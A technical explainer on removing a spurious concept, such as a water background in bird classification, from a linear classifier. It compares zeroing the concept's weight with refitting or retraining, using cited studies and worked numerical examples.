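# Removing a spurious concept from a linear classifier: zeroing its weight or retraining without it

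## Linear readouts, spurious concepts and the two ways to remove one

Many text and image classifiers end in a linear layer. The rest of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Sometimes each number stands for a concept that a person can name. A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds might have one number for webbed feet, one for a hooked beak and one for water. Water is part of the background, but gulls and ducks mostly appear in photographs with water in them, so training gives the water number a positive weight. The classifier then does well on most pictures but badly on a duck in a wood. Someone who finds this weight can set it to zero and leave the others unchanged, or remove the water concept and retrain the last layer. The two methods generally produce different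 classifiers.

The *readout* is the classifier's last layer, and a *concept activation* is a number that measures how strongly a concept is present in an input. Water is a *spurious concept* because it predicts the label in the training data but the designer does not want the classifier to use it. The *kept concepts* are those that remain after the spurious concept is removed. In *biased data*, the spurious concept is correlated with the label, and in *balanced data*, the two are independent.

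For two classes the readout computes

$$s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,a_j(x) + b,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of concept $j$ in input $x$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant, the intercept. A positive score means "waterbird". With more classes, each class has its own weights and intercept, and the highest score wins. Because the score is a plain sum, the part that water contributes to it is exactly $w_{\text{water}}\,a_{\text{water}}(x)$, and one can take that part out without touching any other term.

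### Where nameable features come from

Most networks have no last layer that people can read this way, but researchers have found several ways to add one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to predict a fixed list of human-chosen concepts and then to predict the label from those concepts alone. To classify 200 bird species, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer that predicts the species from them. This readout can be trained on the true concept labels, on the network's predictions of them, or jointly with the concept predictor. Joint training can shift the concept activations towards whatever helps predict the label. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, notes that the activations can then carry information about the label beyond whether their concept is present.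 He also points out that most of these models treat concepts as independent given the image, although birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too.

Concept labels for every training image are expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from a network that somebody has already trained. For each concept they collect about 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets in the network's internal space. The vector $c_j$ perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and the activation is the length of the input's internal vector $f(x)$ along it, in units of $c_j$:

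$$a_j(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_j\rangle}{\lVert c_j\rVert^2}.$$

The example images do not have to come from the task's training data. CLIP is a model that maps images and text into one shared space, so its vector for the text "stripes" can replace the example images entirely.

In both approaches somebody has to write the list of concepts first. A *sparse autoencoder* does without the list: it is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once and many of them interpretable. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split an internal vector $\mathbf x$ into the sum

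$$\mathbf x = \mathbf b + f_1\mathbf v_1 + f_2\mathbf v_2 + \dots + \boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

with a constant vector $\mathbf b$, a fixed direction $\mathbf v_i$ for each feature, activations $f_i$ that are mostly zero, and an error $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ for whatever the features miss. In their autoencoders the error held 1 to 15% of the variance. A person then names the features by looking at the inputs that activate them most. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to CLIP's image vectors and leaves the naming to a multimodal language model.

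A feature's name may not accurately describe what it responds to. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when the meaning of a text changes in a controlled way, the set of active features does not change to match. So a feature labeled "water" may respond to things other than water, or miss some mentions of water.

### Why training puts weight on water

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on land and on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts:

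| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Classifying the training images only by whether they show water would get 4,555 of the 4,795 right, or 95%. Any concept about the bird itself competes with water as a predictor, and concept activations are noisy.

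Suppose the two classes are equally common, activations are either +1 or −1, and the concepts' errors are independent given the label. Water agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a concept for the bird's shape agrees 90% of the time. The best readout for these data weights each concept by its log-odds, which gives $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for water and $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.20$ for shape. Because water has the larger weight, the readout follows it whenever the two disagree, and so classifies every duck in a wood as a landbird. If shape were right 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.60 and the readout would follow shape instead, but the weight on water would still be 2.94. This weight is not a training error, because water is evidence for the label in the biased data, and a readout that ignored it would be less accurate on those data.

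The concept list may also lack the concepts needed to classify the hard cases, in which case the classifier relies partly on water instead. The size of a concept's activations matters too, because training usually adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. A concept whose activations spread five times as widely needs a fifth of the weight for the same effect on the score, and so incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show that for logistic regression the penalty favours directions in which the data vary most. To conclude that it favours spurious concepts in particular, they also assume, based on earlier work, that spurious features tend to lie in those directions.

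The network may still have learned about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained on Waterbirds classify the birds well when a plain grey background replaces the scenery. They conclude that the main fault is how the last layer weights the features. If they are right, repairing only the readout might work.

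### Zeroing, refitting and full retraining

*Zeroing* sets the spurious concept's weight in the trained readout to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. It requires no data or training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who call it pruning, apply it to one class at a time. For example, if every table in the training images came with a dog, they set the weight of "dog" to zero only for the class "table". Zeroing changes the score of every image in which the concept is active, whereas in the interventions Koh and colleagues designed their models for, a user corrects one concept activation in one image.

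Marks and colleagues ablate a feature by holding its activation at zero, which is close to zeroing its weight. For a feature that feeds straight into the readout, the two operations have the same effect, since $w_j \cdot 0 = 0 \cdot a_j$. Ablating a feature in an earlier layer also changes what the later layers compute.

*Refitting* retrains the readout on only the kept concepts, with the feature extractor frozen. The other weights can then adjust to the absence of water. This may restore some lost accuracy, or it may shift weight onto a *proxy*, a kept concept that correlates with water and can substitute for it. *Full retraining* retrains both the feature extractor and the readout.

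People use "retraining from scratch" for at least three different procedures, and arguments about whether it works often turn on which one they mean.

**Refitting on the same biased data.** This is the easiest kind of retraining, because the designer already has the data. In Marks and colleagues' method, the optional last step trains the edited classifier further on the original training set, where the unwanted signal always predicts the label.

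Kirichenko and colleagues replace the last layer with one trained on a small dataset where every combination of label and background is equally common. They keep all the features, including those for the background, so strictly speaking they remove nothing. The background's weight falls only because the data are balanced. Somebody must find such data and label the backgrounds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also train on images from the test conditions, but only as an "oracle", a benchmark that uses data a designer would not normally have.

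In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) have an expert mark the unwanted concepts and then retrain the full model, extractor and readout together. They weight the training examples and alter some of the images so that the removed concepts and the label become roughly independent. They retrain rather than stop at removal because the kept concepts may still carry part of the removed signal, and because the model may have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it performs badly without it.

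The choice of data matters at least as much in full retraining as in refitting. The photographs still contain water after it is removed from the concept list, so a trainable extractor can encode it again under another concept's name. Theory gives some reason to expect this on strongly biased data. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network whose intended rule combines two inputs, while a third input predicts the label by itself. They prove that the network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and then barely learns the intended rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same order of learning in a simplified, linearised model.

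LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only the case where exceptions to the spurious pattern become vanishingly rare. When the share of exceptions stays constant, as with the 5% in Waterbirds, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the spurious feature. This is consistent with what Kirichenko and colleagues found.

### When the starting point matters

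A designer who has zeroed the weight on water and wants to refit could start from the edited weights or from fresh ones. With frozen features and the usual loss, the choice makes no difference to the end result. Take logistic regression with a squared penalty:

$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)+\tau\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \tau>0.$$

Here $a_i$ holds the kept concepts' activations for example $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 or −1. This function is strictly convex, which means that its value halfway between any two different settings of the weights and intercept is below the average of its values at those settings. If two different readouts both had the lowest possible loss, the readout halfway between them would have a lower loss, which is impossible. So there is a single best readout, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting point.

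If the designer zeroes the weight on water but leaves water among the inputs and continues training on the old data, the weight grows back, because the original readout is still the single best one for that data. Refitting therefore has to exclude the concept or hold its weight at zero.

The result holds only if training runs to convergence and the penalty, or something else, makes the loss strictly convex. Training for only a few steps from the edited weights gives a readout between the zeroed and refitted ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a penalty that mixes squared and absolute weights, which is strictly convex as long as the squared part is present. Kirichenko and colleagues penalize only absolute weights, which does not guarantee a single solution. Without any penalty, and with more features than examples, many readouts can fit the data equally well. If the extractor is trained too,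 the loss is no longer convex, and the starting weights can affect which solution training reaches.

### The other datasets, and two kinds of accuracy

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets recur in the experiments.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) contains 12,868 sets of natural photographs in 410 classes. Each set shows one kind of object in one context, such as cats with a sink. Experimenters can train on one context and test on another, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do with tables with a dog beside them and tables without one.

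CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is blond hair and the spurious concept is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The test set has just 180 such images, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of the accuracy on that group.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compiled *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of 397,340 online biographies for predicting which of 28 occupations each person has, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. Marks and colleagues made two subsets of it, a biased one of male professors and female nurses and a balanced one with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

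*Average accuracy* is the share of examples a classifier gets right. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compute it by weighting the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set, so it measures performance under the original, biased conditions. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious concept. The rule that uses only water has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy can only reveal failures in labeled groups, so a second spurious concept could go unnoticed.

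The designer of the bird classifier wanted it to classify pictures by the bird itself. The question is whether zeroing or refitting comes closer to that goal, and how much accuracy each loses on pictures like the training ones, where water helped; on pictures where water misleads; and on any other task that uses the same features.

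## What setting a weight to zero does to the predictions

When the designer zeroes the weight on concept $k$, the score of each input becomes

$$s'(x) = s(x) - w_k\,a_k(x).$$

Setting the water weight to zero subtracts $w_k\,a_k(x)$ from a photograph's score, which leaves the score unchanged if the water activation is zero. The predicted class changes only if the old score was positive and smaller than the amount subtracted. With a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 1, a photograph that scored 4.0 drops to 2.5 and is still classified as a waterbird, while one that scored 1.2 drops to −0.3 and is now classified as a landbird.

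Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, zeroed the weight of the concept "overpriced" in a classifier that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative, because people in different places disagree about what counts as a high price. The prediction switched from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A second language model, which judges whether one text implies another, classified 2,162 of them (79%) as containing a complaint about price. The other 564 must also have had an "overpriced" activation above zero, because activations in this classifier are never negative and zeroing the weight has no effect when the activation is zero. Either that activation also responds to other complaints, or the second model missed some complaints about price.

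Many of these switches were errors according to the dataset's own labels. The most accurate version of the classifier got 98.06% of the 38,000 test reviews right and about 740 wrong. If Sun and colleagues edited that version, nearly 2,000 of the switched reviews went from a right prediction to a wrong one. This is a problem if the designer wants to predict the customer's rating, but not necessarily if the designer wants to predict the quality of the food.

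After the edit, the score no longer responds to $a_k$ as long as the other activations stay fixed. In real photographs they rarely do. Replacing a wood with a lake also brings in reeds, boats and reflections. If the same birds appear once with water and once without, the average scores of the two sets still differ by

$$\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\left(\bar a_j^{\,\text{water}}-\bar a_j^{\,\text{no water}}\right).$$

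If "reeds" has a weight of 0.8 and its average activation is 0.5 higher in pictures with water than in pictures without, reeds alone still raise the average score of the pictures with water by 0.4 relative to the others after the weight on "water" is set to zero.

Sometimes the other activations cannot stay fixed, even in principle. With the activations that Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, moving the internal vector by $c_k$ raises $a_k$ by 1 and changes every other $a_j$ by $\langle c_j,c_k\rangle/\lVert c_j\rVert^2$, which is zero only if the two concept vectors are perpendicular. They also build a hybrid classifier, in which a second linear layer reads the whole internal vector to make up for what the concepts miss. Zeroing a concept's weight leaves this second layer unchanged, and they warn that it may still contain information about the spurious concept.

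An activation can also respond to more than the concept it stands for. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct colours, with red tied to the first internal dimension. Zeroing that dimension's weights raised the squared error on red from 0.00 to 0.33, as they intended, but also raised the error on cyan by 0.34, because cyan used the same dimension. When they added a training penalty that kept other colours off the dimension, zeroing destroyed red and left cyan intact. Similarly, if a "water" activation also responds to webbed feet, zeroing its weight removes that activation's information about the feet from the prediction too.

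### Replacing the activation with zero or with its average

Since zeroing a weight amounts to fixing the activation at zero, it matters whether zero is a sensible value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components inside language models, says there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral and lists several replacements that other researchers use, including the component's average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the average removes only the variation.

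In a linear readout the difference is easy to work out. If $\bar a_k$ is the average activation, fixing the activation there gives

$$s_{\text{mean}}(x) = s(x) - w_k\left(a_k(x)-\bar a_k\right) = s'(x) + w_k\,\bar a_k.$$

Zeroing a concept's weight gives the same scores as replacing its activation with the average, except for a constant shift equal to the weight times the average activation. With a weight of 1.5 and an average activation of 0.6, zeroing lowers the average score by 0.9, and raising the intercept by 0.9 makes the two readouts identical. Without that correction, both readouts rank the inputs in the same order but place the boundary between the classes at different points in the ranking.

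That shift can determine whether the edit works. In the earlier example, with activations of +1 or −1 and weights of 2.94 for water and 2.20 for shape, zeroing the weight on water raises the score of a duck in a wood from negative to 2.20, so the classifier now labels it a waterbird.

If the same activations are coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, the weights must be 5.89 for water and 4.39 for shape, with an intercept of −5.14, to give the same scores as before. The duck in the wood has a water activation of 0, so zeroing the water weight leaves its score at 4.39 − 5.14 = −0.75. A duck on a lake now also scores −0.75, and the edited readout classifies every bird as a landbird. Replacing the water activation with its average of 0.5 instead adds 2.94 to the intercept and brings both ducks back to 2.20. The two codings describe the same classifier and differ only in what an activation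 of zero means.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) favours a third option, replacing a component's value with a constant chosen to minimise the loss. In a two-class linear classifier, this means refitting the intercept and leaving the remaining weights unchanged.

In some classifiers, setting a weight to zero has the same effect as fixing the concept's activation at its average. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) rescales every activation to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, so an absent concept has a negative activation and contributes to the score. About 26% of the pictures in the Waterbirds training set show water, so a perfect water detector rescaled in this way would give 1.69 for pictures with water and −0.59 for the rest. Zeroing a positive weight on it would lower the scores of pictures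 with water and raise the scores of the rest. Sun and colleagues instead set negative activations to zero, because they could not tell whether a negative value meant that the concept was absent or that its opposite was present.

### What happens to the other classes

With more than two classes, the classifier usually turns the scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_d e^{s_d}}.$$

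The probabilities have to add up to one, so changing one class's logit changes every class's probability. Suppose three classes have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the spurious concept contributes 0.8 to the first.

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| After the edit | 1.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.21 |

The second class is still 1.65 times as probable as the third, because neither logit has changed. The odds of the first class against each of the others have fallen by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. The first class is still the most probable, but if the concept had contributed more than 1.0 to its logit, the second class would now be more probable. In a model with a separate yes-or-no output for each task, zeroing a weight in one output leaves the others unchanged.

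Removing concept $k$ from every class, as in the method of Enouen and Galhotra, changes the log-odds between classes $c$ and $d$ by $-(w_{c,k}-w_{d,k})\,a_k(x)$, where $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of concept $k$ for class $c$. Only the difference between the weights matters, so removing a concept with the same weight for every class would not change the probabilities. Removing a concept for the whole task also removes it from classes where it was legitimate. For example, removing "dog" because it is a poor sign of a table also prevents the classifier from using it to recognize a kennel, for which it is a good sign.

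Setting a concept's weight to zero for one class tends to make the classifier under-predict that class. In the example where tables always came with a dog, training adjusted the weights for "table" so that the table's own features and the dog together would outscore the other classes. Zeroing the dog's weight removes its contribution to the "table" score without replacing it, while "chair" and "desk" keep all their weights. The classifier therefore assigns pictures of a table with a dog to other classes more often than before. Pictures of a table alone may not benefit either. If the dog concept has an activation of zero when no dog is present, their "table" score is unchanged, and training never had to make that score high enough to win without the dog.

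### Rescaling the weights that are left

Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a correction that also needs no data, which they call Prune+Normalize. After setting the chosen weights to zero, they multiply the remaining weights of the class by a common factor:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1+\frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_R\rVert_1}\right).$$

Here $w_P$ holds the removed weights, $w_R$ holds the remaining ones, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. The factor restores the L1 norm of the class's weights to its value before the edit.

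Suppose "table" has weights of 1.0 for a dog, 1.2 for legs and 0.8 for a flat top, for a total of 3.0. Removing the dog leaves 2.0, so rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 1 + 1.0/2.0 = 1.5. This gives 1.8 for legs and 1.2 for a flat top, which restores the total to 3.0. With both remaining activations at 1 and no intercept, a picture of a table without a dog scores 2.0 both before the edit and after zeroing, but 3.0 after rescaling. If "chair" scores 2.5 on the same picture, only the rescaled readout gives the correct prediction. This may be why rescaling gained more accuracy than zeroing alone in the MetaShift experiments.

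Rescaling is a crude correction. It keeps the remaining weights in the same proportions, so if training gave the flat top too little weight because the dog was easier to use, the flat top still has too little weight relative to the others. Rescaling also raises the table score of anything else with legs. And restoring the sum of the weights does not restore the average score. If dogs have an average activation of 0.1 over all pictures, and legs and flat tops have 0.4 each, zeroing lowers the average table score by 0.1 and rescaling adds 0.4, so the class could be over-predicted. In a two-class readout with no intercept, rescaling cannot change any prediction, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number.

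### What the edit needs

Zeroing a weight requires no data, but it does require knowing which concept is spurious and having access to the weights. Mean replacement also requires the concept's average activation.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may not know which concept is spurious, and they asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to identify spurious concepts by inspection. For each classifier, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for one class and chose which to remove, without seeing the classifier's accuracy. They took 34 seconds per classifier on average.

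Without data, a designer cannot tell how many correct predictions an edit will spoil. Oikarinen and colleagues worked on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It misclassified a picture of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Changing the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 for that picture corrected the prediction. Zeroing the weight of "a hat" would have removed the concept's contribution in every picture, including those of real bonnets.

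The lasting repairs were smaller changes, each raising a concept's weight for the right class and lowering it for the wrong one by the same amount. Five such edits altered 10 of the 4.5 million weights. On the validation pictures, they corrected 38 predictions and spoiled 17, a net gain of 21 among the 500 pictures in the affected classes. Only edits that turned out to help were kept, so an edit made without that check would probably do worse.

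### Editing a network without named concepts

Without named concepts, the designer first has to find where the spurious concept is represented. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity just before the readout. They used a small set of labelled pictures to rank the features by how strongly their activations correlated with the spurious concept, then set the top 1% to zero and left the readout unchanged. Removing feature $i$, with activation $f_i$ and direction $\mathbf v_i$, changes the score by $-(w\cdot\mathbf v_i)\,f_i(x)$, which is the formula for zeroing a weight, with $w\cdot\mathbf v_i$ as the weight.

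With 25 labelled pictures per group, zeroing the spurious concept's weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.9% to 83.3% for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Retraining the last layer on the same pictures, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, reached 78.4%. Retraining did better for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, reaching 58.4%, while zeroing raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%.

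*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) zeroes the readout's weights on many unnamed features for each class but then retrains the remaining weights, so its method is a form of refitting.

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change a single weight instead. They first copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious concept, for example to tell water backgrounds from land. Then they score each connection in that layer by how strongly it responds to the concept, how much the loss depends on it, and how far its activations are confined to a few classes. The connection with the highest score shows which feature to edit in the original readout. There they replace the weight $w_j$ with

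$$w_j^{\text{new}} = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights of the class. This turns the class's decision surface at right angles to its old position. Hakemi and colleagues describe the result as cancelling the weight's effect, but the new weight is not zero. If a class has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 and the first is the one to edit, it becomes −(0.25 + 1)/0.5 = −2.5. The score now responds five times as steeply to the feature, in the opposite direction.

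They therefore usually move the weight only part of the way, to $r\,w_j^{\text{new}} + (1-r)\,w_j$, where the rate $r$ is between 0 and 1. The weight passes through zero at $r = w_j^2/(\lVert w\rVert_2^2+1)$, which is 1/6 in the example. In a readout with about two thousand features, one weight is normally a tiny part of the total, so it reaches zero at a very small rate. The best rates were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in percent. At such rates the edited weight is probably well below zero and offsets other features that also carry the background.

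The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in per cent. They report worst-group accuracy and its gap to the average, so the averages in the table are the sums of those two figures. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs against backgrounds that were not in the training data.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, unedited | 75.3 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Worst group, one weight edited | 93.2 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
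| Worst group, last layer retrained on balanced data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Average, unedited | 99.7 | 95.9 | 72.9 |
| Average, one weight edited | 95.1 | 90.3 | 78.4 |

Zeroing one weight was enough to match retraining on Waterbirds and beat it on MetaShift, but it was not enough on CelebA. The edit lowered average accuracy by about five points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The method needs much more data than zeroing a named concept. Training the copy took 16,788 pictures for Waterbirds and all 202,599 pictures, with gender labels, for CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues say they need no labels for the combinations of class and spurious concept. But they choose $r$ by checking whether the worst group changes or the average drops too far, and identifying the worst group requires those labels.

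The edit also depends on finding a feature that belongs mostly to the unwanted concept. Hakemi and colleagues took a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even and tried to make it fail on one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, which they think shares its features with 8. They offer a similar explanation for CelebA, where the features for gender and hair colour overlap more than those for birds and backgrounds do.

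## How refitting changes the weights that remain

The readout's weights were all trained with the water activation among the inputs. If the beak and the water both indicate a waterbird, each concept needs a smaller weight than it would alone. Zeroing the water's weight leaves the beak's weight at that smaller value, while refitting trains it again without the water. Under squared loss, which is the average squared difference between the score and a numerical target, an exact formula gives the change in the remaining weights. Most classifiers use the logistic loss, which requires a modified formula.

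### The omitted-variable formula

Let $t$ be the target, for example +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Subtract from $t$ and from every activation its average over the training data, so that the readout needs no intercept. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that this leaves the other weights unchanged. Write $a_k$ for the activation of the concept to be removed and $\mathbf a$ for the list of kept activations. The original readout then splits the target into

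$$t = \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a + w_k a_k + e,$$

where $e$ is the error. At the best weights $e$ is uncorrelated with every concept in the fit, because otherwise a small change in some weight would reduce the squared error.

Now predict the removed concept from the kept ones, again by least squares:

$$a_k = \boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf a + r.$$

The coefficient $\delta_j$ is the amount by which the predicted water activation rises when kept concept $j$ rises by one and the other kept concepts stay fixed. The remainder $r$ is the part of the water activation that no weighted sum of the kept concepts can reproduce. Putting the second equation into the first gives

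$$t = (\mathbf w + w_k\boldsymbol\delta)\cdot\mathbf a + (w_k r + e).$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with every kept concept, and only the least-squares fit on the kept concepts leaves an error with that property. The refitted weights are therefore

$$\mathbf w^{\text{refit}} = \mathbf w + w_k\,\boldsymbol\delta.$$

Refitting without water adds to each kept concept's weight the removed weight times that concept's coefficient in the regression of water on the kept concepts. If the coefficient is negative, the concept's weight decreases.

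According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Fisher published a special case of this formula in 1925 and Cochran a general version in 1938, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula. It is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly in any dataset, whether or not the true relation is linear. It also covers the removal of several concepts at once, in which case each is regressed on the kept concepts and the contributions are added up.

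Econometricians call the added term "bias" because they want to know $\mathbf w$, such as how much a year of schooling raises wages among equally able people, and the term mixes in the effect of unmeasured ability. The same term is useful for predicting wages without a measure of ability. In the bird classifier, zeroing keeps weights that describe how the target changes with the beak among pictures with the same amount of water, while refitting finds the best guess from the beak alone, given how beaks and water occurred together in the training data.

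### How much the training error rises

The same equations give the cost of each edit. Zeroing leaves the error $w_k a_k + e$, and refitting leaves $w_k r + e$. Since $e$ is uncorrelated with both $a_k$ and $r$, the average squared error rises by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_k), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refit}} = w_k^2\,(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(a_k),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the removed concept's variance that the kept concepts predict. If the activations do not average zero and nobody corrects the intercept, zeroing costs a further $(w_k\bar a_k)^2$.

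The two edits agree when $\boldsymbol\delta$ is zero, because then $R^2$ is zero too. This is unusual on biased data, because a kept concept that predicts the label normally predicts water as well. If the kept concepts predict water almost perfectly, for instance because one of them is a second background concept, refitting barely worsens the training fit, but it also removes almost none of water's influence.

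The designer can calculate from the original fit how much refitting without the concept will raise the training error. *Linear Model and Extensions* proves that two standard tests of whether a single variable matters give the same number, $F$. One divides the variable's weight by its standard error and squares the result. The other compares the summed squared errors with and without the variable. Refitting without the variable therefore raises the average squared error over $n$ training examples by $F\hat\sigma^2/n$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated error variance of the original fit.

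### An example with a beak and water

Suppose the target $t$ has variance 1. The beak score is $t$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so its variance is 2 and its covariance with $t$ is 1. The water score has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with $t$. If the noise in the beak score has nothing to do with water, the two scores have a covariance of 0.8. The best weights solve

$$2w_{\text{beak}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{water}} = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_{\text{beak}} + w_{\text{water}} = 0.8,$$

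which gives 0.265 for the beak and 0.588 for water.

Zeroing water's weight leaves the beak's weight at 0.265. Refitting without water raises the beak's weight to 0.265 + 0.588 × 0.4 = 0.5, where 0.588 is water's original weight and 0.4 is the coefficient from regressing water on the beak (0.8/2). The original readout has a squared error of 0.265. Zeroing adds 0.588² = 0.346 to that error. Refitting adds only 0.346 × 0.68 = 0.235, because the beak predicts 32% of the variance in water.

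| | Beak weight | Water weight | Squared error in training | Squared error once water is independent of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.265 | 0.957 |
| Zeroed | 0.265 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Refitted | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column shows errors on balanced data, where the water term is noise and adds 0.346 to the error of the beak term. The resulting error of 0.957 is hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting the average. The two edited readouts do not use water, and the relation between beak and target has not changed, so their errors stay the same.

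Between these two conditions, the original readout's error is 0.957 − 0.865$\rho$, where $\rho$ is the new correlation between water and the target. This error is lower than the refitted readout's when $\rho$ is above about 0.53, and lower than the zeroed readout's when $\rho$ is above 0.40. Either edit therefore reduces accuracy if the correlation weakens only a little, as a designer might expect. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, the original readout's error would be 1.65.

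### When the two edits classify differently

With one kept concept and a threshold at zero, the zeroed and refitted readouts in this example classify every picture identically, because both multiply the same beak score by a positive weight (0.265 and 0.5). If all the quantities follow normal distributions and the class is the sign of $t$, both readouts get 75% right, with or without the shift. The original readout gets 83% right in training and 62% after the shift.

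The two edits differ in calibration, or how closely the score matches the average target. Among birds with a beak score of 2, the average target is 1.0. The refitted readout predicts 1.0 and the zeroed one 0.53. This matters if someone compares the score with other classes' scores, or sends every picture that scores below a cutoff to an expert. With a cutoff of 0.4, the refitted readout accepts birds with a beak score above 0.8, while the zeroed one accepts only those above 1.5.

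Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose rescaling the kept weights by a common factor to restore the total of the weights. Here that raises the beak's weight to 0.853, which is too high and makes the squared error 0.749, worse than after zeroing. A common factor is still the right kind of correction if every concept, water included, is a multiple of $t$ plus its own independent noise, because refitting then multiplies all the kept weights by one number. In that case, refitting gives the same classifications as zeroing at a threshold of zero, even with many kept concepts.

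They do change when water affects the kept concepts unequally. Add a webbed-feet score to the example, again $t$ plus noise of variance 1, but suppose that water tends to hide the feet, so that this noise has a covariance of −0.3 with the water score. The original readout then has these weights:

| | Beak | Webbed feet | Water | Squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.134 | 0.297 | 0.545 | 0.134 |
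| Zeroed | 0.134 | 0.297 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Refitted | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

While water is in the readout, it partly makes up for hidden feet, so the feet can carry more weight than the beak. Without water, beak and feet are equally reliable, but zeroing leaves the feet with more than twice the beak's weight. A bird with a beak score of 1.0 and a feet score of −0.6 gets −0.04 from the zeroed readout and +0.13 from the refitted one, so the two readouts put it in different classes. Such birds are fairly rare, and under normal distributions zeroing classifies 79.4% of birds correctly and refitting 80.4%.

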